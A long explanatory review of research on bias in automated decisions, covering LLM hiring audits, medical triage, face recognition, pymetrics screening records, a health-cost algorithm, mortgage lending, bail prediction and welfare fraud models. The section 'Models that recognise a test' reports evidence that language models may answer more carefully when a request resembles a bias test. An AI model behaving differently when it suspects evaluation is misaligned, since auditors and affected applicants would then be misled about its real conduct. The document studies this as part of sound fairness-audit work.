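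Most firms discriminated mildly and a few heavily, with the worst fifth accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, of which no more than about one should be a false positive. An average across many employers, or many models, can hide discrimination in both directions. In this study, the average gap between men and women was close to zero only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

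The callback gaps varied little between the outside companies that run the firms' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between firms. Firms that made their callbacks from a central office had much smaller gaps.

### Language models in the recruiter's place

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave the same kind of test to 14 language models. The study used about 6,000 real job postings and four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model was prompted to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

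Only pairs that received two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as Kline and colleagues found among human employers. McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is

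χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which comes to about 186 here. If the model ignored the names, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Two more also favoured Black names, but their gaps did not remain significant after correction for the number of models. The other four had no significant gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested on sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

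Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to shape models' behaviour after initial training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also included only one model from 2023, so their evidence for a trend across model generations is weak. They do not regard the reversal as progress towards fairness, since a screener that favours Black names also treats people differently because of race.

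Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and covered lending and medical triage as well as hiring. They wrote 12 profiles for each field under 40 different names and made 40,726 requests to five models. In each request, they asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four people.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups before collecting the data. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would look significant at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. None remained significant. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2, which excludes a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's.

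The order in which candidates were listed had a clearer effect. Those listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, or about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest effect of race or sex on the same rankings. The estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more than race or sex, but it matters at least about as much. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically would give whoever came first a small advantage unrelated to their qualifications.

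The null result is stronger evidence for hiring than for lending or triage. Extra hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the 0.067 places reported in an earlier study, but a penalty of that size could have gone unnoticed in the other two fields. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The study used short prompts and synthetic profiles, mostly with the models' reasoning mode switched off. It did not examine any vendor's finished product, such as the Workday screening software at issue in a US class action.

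### The question and the cue

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a five-point scale, and also scored Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places below white claimants and treated Black and white claimants about equally. A study that used only one format would have missed the reversal for Asian claimants.

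Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in their three fields. When they reran Lukk's materials, the effects were in the same directions as in the original study but were too uncertain to count as a replication. Their rankings allowed ties, and they suspect that forcing a model to rank nearly identical people without ties may create part of the effect.

Lukk also describes a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, in which the models preferred women's names when choosing among candidates but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. A test that recorded only yes-or-no decisions would have missed the salary gap.

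In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found the most consistent gap in salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model was prompted to act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions received higher average estimates from every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

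These résumés differed in more than the name. In one example, the woman was "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more, so Keita and colleagues swapped the male and female descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four of the models again. The male-coded descriptions raised the pay estimate in every case. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models under the ordinary recruiter prompt, but in only one under the senior expert prompt.

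Some models therefore reacted to sex itself, though much of the original gap came from the wording. Real résumés may well differ in wording in this way, so the combined gap is still relevant to employers. Most of the models were old or small, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the result may not hold for the systems employers buy today.

A name is only one of many signals of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signals: names, African American dialect, earlier conversations with the user, and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, all written so that the right answer did not depend on race or sex.

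They then measured how each cue changed the answers across the prompts and correlated these changes between cues. Two lists of Black names from different sources produced nearly the same changes, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those of other cues for the same group. On average, Black and white versions of the same cue had more similar effects (0.98) than different cues for the same race (0.66). In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users when tested with some cues and disfavour them when tested with others.

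Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. A model that treats applicants the same regardless of their names could still disadvantage them for how they write. However, the different suggestions may partly reflect the model's difficulty interpreting the dialect.

### The wording of job adverts

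In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the job advert, which most tests keep fixed while changing the candidate. They asked six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate whose sex or race the prompt explicitly stated.

Women received an average score of 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's scores differed much less, at 7.11 and 6.85 respectively. The two kinds of advert also described different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator, but most of the effect for women remained when the models were given the description without the job title.

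For race, one version of each advert used inclusive language about equal opportunity. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite hiring has linked to exclusion by race and class.

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
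| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

White candidates had the lowest score under both kinds of advert. Kitahara and Yamaguchi still conclude that the coded language penalises candidates who are not white, because those candidates' scores fell furthest. The experiment is better evidence that these models respond strongly to the combination of a racial label and an advert's tone than that they prefer white candidates. The labels matter because few real applications state the applicant's race in the text.

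More detailed context can change results in larger models too. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic hiring details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. These gaps are much larger than those Gao and colleagues found with a bare prompt, which is a good reason to test a hiring tool with the instructions and documents it will use in practice.

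### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who knows the research would recognise two résumés that differ only in the names Emily and Lakisha as a bias test, and the training data of language models includes a lot of that research. If a model responds more carefully when a request resembles a test, the results will understate its bias in ordinary use.

Lukk found some evidence of this by asking models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, which disguised the comparison, it did so only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of which group they favoured, so random differences did not cancel out.

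An equal split is also the right answer when people have identical needs. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to distinguish good judgement from a reaction to being tested by giving the models applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied those every time too, so the ties were not specific to race. But when asked what the request was for, the models also described the hobby comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, so the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

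Even whether models recognise a disguised test is hard to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran let the models describe such a test in their own words, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. When the models were given a list of possible purposes, they chose a fairness test 70% of the time. But they also chose it for 74% of comparison requests that contained no contrast between groups, so the list itself evidently prompted that answer.

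Finding no discrimination in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence about real use. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring result is stronger evidence than most because it includes disguised rankings, which the models rarely described as tests unless the question suggested that they were.

### Random variation and medical decisions

Language models can give different answers to the same request. A test that counts how often a decision changes when the patient's sex is changed must therefore also count how often it changes when the same request is repeated.

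Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an emergency triage test in which changing the patient's sex altered the decisions of five models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. They also cite a study of clinical systems in which repeating the same request altered 2.5% to 23.7% of decisions, depending on the model. The two studies used different set-ups, so one cannot subtract the second range from the first, but random variation could account for much of the lower figures in the first. A changed decision may also help the patient as easily as harm her. Another triage test they cite found harmful changes in priority for patients who were homeless or had a psychiatric history, but no such changes by race.

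In their own experiments, Young and Matthews gave 24 configurations of 17 models cases of patients in pain. Doctors in the United States have tended to undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients, and a model could learn this pattern from medical text. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex remained significant after correction. Differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker because one of the two experiments could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

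The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white male patients, some configurations recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and others in 93%. A hospital that checked only for differences between groups could approve any of these models without noticing that many must be badly wrong about the dose.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical mistake that can make noise look like bias. In an early draft, they compared the range of six groups' scores with the difference between two repeated runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two. After the correction, a small difference remained in hiring, to the disadvantage of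 applicants with white men's names.

### People who review biased advice

Organisations that use automated advice often promise that a person will make the final decision. Human review corrects bias only if reviewers are willing to overrule the system in the right cases.

In 2025 Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of certain races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi. The researchers built in the bias deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how common biased advice is.

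Reviewers who work alone are unlikely to notice a small gap in how a system treats two groups. Suppose a system recommends about 24% of applicants, with a gap of 2.1 percentage points between the groups, the figures from Kline and colleagues' experiment. An analyst would need roughly 6,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A recruiter who reads a few dozen résumés a day will see no pattern, and each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. Someone therefore has to analyse the decisions together, in addition to any review of individual cases.

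Human reviewers also have biases, as the correspondence tests on employers showed. A company that replaces a fair model's recommendations with its recruiters' judgement could make discrimination worse.

### Face recognition

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, made unequal error rates in face analysis widely known. It tested three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Because the programs classified faces rather than identifying people, these figures do not measure the risk that police will match a photograph to the wrong person.

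The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied that risk in 2019 by testing 189 algorithms. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, although some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference.

A police search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. Operators of the system used with the Police National Database can set the number of matches returned and a threshold that the score must reach, according to a report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute. If the person is not in the database, any match above the threshold is false. Raising the threshold prevents some of these false matches, but the search then misses more people who are in the database.

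The laboratory's tests at a lower threshold found very large differences between groups. The table below gives the rates from a news report in the AI Incident Database. The last column applies them to 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database being searched.

| Group | False positive rate | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
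| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and Black women accounted for nearly all of it. Reporting only one rate for Black people would have hidden a roughly 25-fold difference between Black women and Black men.

In another system, the gap depended on the match threshold. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. When the laboratory tested that system in 2023, it found very few false positives and no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that at 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and affected significantly more Black people.

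At 0.62 the test produced one false positive, and at 0.64 none. One error is too few to reveal a difference between groups, and a larger test might find more, so the result does not support ID Tech Wire's conclusion that this completely eliminates the possibility of demographic bias. The test does show that false matches of any kind are rare at these settings, which is arguably more important to the people walking past.

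False matches also become more likely as the database grows. At a threshold of 0.6, the live system would falsely match about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, according to Computer Weekly. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, a search of 19 million photographs at that threshold would produce a false match about 27% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent and the police database uses different software, but the calculation illustrates why a threshold that is safe for a small watchlist may be much too low for a national database.

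Police also have a reason to prefer lower thresholds, which give them more leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system on the national database after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

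Officers are supposed to treat a face recognition match as only a lead and check it, but the checks sometimes fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match. It also describes a US retailer whose staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

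The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm for the police database and says it showed "no statistically significant" bias in tests, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of test photographs and the threshold used. If the true false positive rates were 0.1% for white people and 0.5% for Black people, a test with 500 people from each group would produce an average of only 0.5 and 2.5 false positives, and would probably miss the fivefold difference.

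## Records from deployed hiring, health and credit systems

Controlled tests mostly use invented applicants, so they cannot show how many real people a system turned away or who those people were. Researchers need records from a system in use to find that out, and companies rarely share them. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from the screening vendor pymetrics. These were the first records that let researchers follow real applicants across many employers.

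### From games to a score

The records include 555 models, which means that many positions share one. All the models use much the same information, because 12 of the games are the same for every position and pymetrics reuses each applicant's results. Each model scores applicants using its own weights for the features of their play, which depend on how the employer's chosen staff played. Risk-taking might raise an applicant's score in a model for traders, for instance, but lower it in one for claims checkers.

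### How pooling hides disparities

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90 (52.5/58.3), above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had also found no cause for concern in pooled data.

But a Black applicant for one job gains nothing from a high recommendation rate for another, and US guidelines apply the test job by job. Suppose a vendor screens for two positions:

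| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 80 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Position 2 | 40 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 104 of 200 | 0.87 |

The pooled figures pass, although the first position clearly fails. Pooling can even hide a disparity that disadvantages the same group in every job. Suppose the vendor recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for a warehouse job, and 40% and 30% for an analyst job. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If 900 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the warehouse job while white applicants divide evenly, the pooled rates are 57% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.95.

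Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. This left 772 positions for Black applicants. In 136 of them (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The researchers then corrected for the number of tests, keeping the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After this correction, 82 positions (10.6%) showed adverse impact, the US term for a disparity large enough to invite scrutiny, on Black applicants, as did 47 of 883 positions for Asian applicants and four of 877 for white applicants.

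Black applicants sent about 40,000 applications, 25.87% of their total, to the 82 positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Few positions (1.75%) had adverse impact on women overall, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

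The researchers compared each group with whichever group did best at that position. This exaggerates the gaps, because at positions with few applicants the best group did well partly by luck. But the exaggeration applies to every group, so it cannot explain why the test flagged 82 positions for Black applicants and only four for white applicants.

These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. A company-funded review of seven models had confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish what went wrong, but later applicants may have differed from the people in the data pymetrics used for its checks. Pooling has some official support, since the guidance for New York City's audit rule appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

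### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, its models may also keep rejecting the same people. Bommasani and colleagues call it "systemic rejection" when a person gets no recommendation for any position they apply to.

If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both (0.4 × 0.4). If the employers use the same model, 40% will be. Pymetrics' clients fall between these extremes. They shared 42 models across companies, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Most were assessed by different models that gave similar weights to the same game results.

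Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but this figure is less reliable because it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

The researchers calculated their own baseline more carefully, using the actual rejection rate of each position. They estimated how often a different, randomly chosen applicant would have been rejected for every position on one person's list. The observed rate of systemic rejection exceeded this baseline for every number of applications.

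The researchers then ran the same calculation on the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large US firms, and found that repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may therefore be specific to relying on one vendor. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics records show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering would disappear if employers used different vendors.

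Applicants might also face systemic rejection because they chose unsuitable jobs. The researchers could test this because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay. They had the company run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Of the 939 people with usable results, none was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

The researchers also simulated a more realistic search than applying for 495 jobs. They limited each person to models that had assessed anyone assessed by at least one of the same models as that person, an average of 145 models per person. It took 25 applications for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

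Most of the applicants (84%) applied to only one position screened by pymetrics, so few could have been rejected many times by this vendor. Repeated rejection would be a more serious problem with a dominant vendor. By May 2023, over 60% of the 100 largest US companies used HireVue, another screening company.

### What the hiring records leave out

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to hide some adverse impact, because it leaves many positions with too few applicants of known race to test for it. It could also distort the results in either direction if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't.

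The data end in December 2022, a few months after pymetrics changed owners, and the models may have changed since. The current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Many of the applicants were outside the United States, and the most common city was London, so a US legal standard may not apply to some of the positions.

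The biggest gap in the records is job performance. They do not show whether the people pymetrics rejected would have done the job well, or whether a model with smaller disparities would have served employers as well. Both questions are relevant to whether the disparities are lawful.

### Health spending as a measure of need

The best evidence of harm from a badly chosen label comes from health care, where researchers had data on a system's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

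The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

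The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

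Spending differs from need because patients generate costs only when they get care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. So even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

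The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is widely quoted, but a real algorithm is unlikely to reach it because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly.

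A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients who scored highest under each model.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
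| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made the model better at finding ill people but worse at finding expensive ones. Whether that loss matters depends on the programme's goals, which included saving money, so predicting costs had some justification. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so illness or avoidable costs would be a better target.

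The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new prediction target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The study did not name the manufacturer, but New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about an algorithm from its subsidiary Optum. They called the results unlawful and told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost. It also said the model was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The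 model did predict cost well, but that did not answer the criticism.

The federal rule in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* now forbids the health providers it covers to discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. This second duty would cover Optum's algorithm, which excluded race, only because it used age and sex. A court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider rule in 2025, but HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

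Later research has looked for ways to catch bad labels early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies the choice of inputs in the same case. Extra inputs can do harm when the label is flawed. For example, living far from a clinic may reduce a patient's spending without making her healthier. Adding distance to the model would improve its cost predictions but lower her priority for help.

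### Machine learning in mortgage lending

Changing what the algorithm predicted helped in health care. Mortgage lenders already predict something close to what they care about, whether borrowers will repay, but more accurate predictions can still widen the gaps between groups.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used US mortgage records to compare machine learning with logistic regression, the traditional method of predicting default. Machine learning was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from its use.

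Suppose, for example, that an old model gives every borrower a 4% risk of default. A new model correctly separates them into people with a 2% risk and people with a 7% risk. If 80% of group A and 40% of an equally large group B are in the safer category, the average predicted risk falls to 3% for A and rises to 5% for B. Most of A will then pay less interest and most of B will pay more, even though the new model is right about everyone.

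Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways a better model could produce such a result. It might infer borrowers' race from other data, which they call triangulation, or fit more complicated relationships between default and legitimate inputs such as income, which they call flexibility. They attribute most of the change to flexibility. If they are right, checking whether a model can infer race would miss the main cause.

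Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning would probably increase approvals in every group, although average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a column for VoxEU, they wrote that disadvantaged groups would benefit from approval decisions, while the unequal effects would appear in the rates that approved borrowers paid. In the example above, a lender that accepted only risks below 3% would refuse everyone under the old model. Under the new one it would accept 80% of A and 40% of B, so both groups would gain access to credit, but a gap would open between their approval rates.

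These results are a forecast, because Fuster and colleagues built the models themselves and estimated how lenders would respond using a simplified model of the credit market. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines the interest rates that lenders actually charged. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. At online lenders, which rely more on algorithms, this gap was about the same as at other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, but smaller for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The data end in 2019, so they provide little evidence about the models that lenders use now.

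### Comparisons with human decisions

An algorithm with a disparity may be fairer than the people it replaces, or than those people working with its advice. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had the final say on many patients, as UnitedHealth emphasised. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%, so the doctors corrected little, if any, of the bias.

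It is harder to compare a model fairly with a judge in bail decisions, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases him. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants and jails the 50 who behave alarmingly in court. Five of the other 50 reoffend, a rate of 10%. If 20 of the jailed defendants would also have reoffended, the true rate for all 100 is 25%. A model that has data on defendants' ages but not their behaviour in court will learn the 10% figure and treat all young defendants as safe. It will seem to make better decisions than the judge, because the data don't include the crimes that jail prevented.

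Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved the problem of missing outcomes for jailed defendants, using bail decisions in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They used an algorithm to select additional people from this group to jail, until the total jailed matched a strict judge's. They could then compare the algorithm's additional choices with the strict judge's.

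In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the same random assignment to estimate that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges' unequal treatment of equally risky people.

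These studies are good evidence that an algorithm could do better than judges, but weaker evidence that giving judges a score would help. The simulations assume the algorithm's decisions take effect, whereas real judges can ignore them or follow them unevenly, as judges in Kentucky did.

Human hiring decisions are not obviously fairer than algorithmic ones. Bommasani and colleagues note that employers discriminated against Black names for about 7% of positions in Kline and colleagues' experiment, while 10.62% of pymetrics positions showed adverse impact. The two figures are not directly comparable because the pymetrics applicants also differed in ways other than race.

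Evidence on recruiters who use algorithms is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Bo Cowgill and others in which following an algorithm's advice helped employers find better or less traditional candidates. They also cite a 2024 study by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, in which recruiters with algorithmic advice made more discriminatory judgements than recruiters without it.

The design of the algorithm may explain some of the variation. Li, Raymond and Bergman (*Hiring as Exploration*, 2020) built several résumé screeners from the records of a large US company. A conventional screener, trained to pick the applicants most likely to get an offer after an interview, chose better candidates than the company's recruiters did, but far fewer Black and Hispanic ones. Another version raised the scores of applicants whose prospects were harder to predict, often because the company had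 interviewed few people like them. It also chose better candidates than the recruiters did, and its selections were more diverse.

The second screener also reduces the problem of missing outcomes, because the company sees how people it would otherwise have rejected perform. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and record who repays. It would probably lose money on some of the loans, and a court that released defendants for the same reason would risk other people's safety.

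## Investigations of welfare fraud algorithms

Welfare agencies rarely publish data on how their fraud models treat different groups, so most public knowledge of these models comes from journalists, campaigners, auditors and courts. Their investigations can uncover a model's code, officials' written justifications for its design and the experiences of people it harmed, but not how common the harm is, because investigators choose systems they already suspect. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists eight Dutch government systems with known biases, but there is no comparable list of systems without known biases.

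Access also affects which systems outsiders can study. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports has investigated welfare fraud models in five European countries. It sometimes fought for over a year to get code and data, according to its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. But Amsterdam, which had taken great care over its model, released the material immediately.

### From a score to a home visit

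Most of these models give each claimant a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials investigate the claimants with the highest scores, or everyone above a cut-off. In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the French MP Catherine Couturier described an earlier model used by France's family benefits agency, CNAF. It gave each fact about a household a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, added up the weights and converted the total into a score.

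Even a fairly accurate model will mostly select innocent people if few claimants have done anything wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimants receive money they are not entitled to, and a model flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 30 people who were wrongly paid and 95 innocent people, so about three-quarters of the investigations will be unnecessary.

In Amsterdam, welfare investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigation can also delay payments that people urgently need. Figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, show that more than half of its investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

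French inspectors sometimes check whether a claimant, usually a woman, really lives alone. A former inspector told the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2026) that colleagues may note the number plates of cars parked outside her home and ask the police who owns them. Inspectors can do this no matter how the agency selected the claimant, but a risk score affects which claimants are subjected to these checks.

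### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

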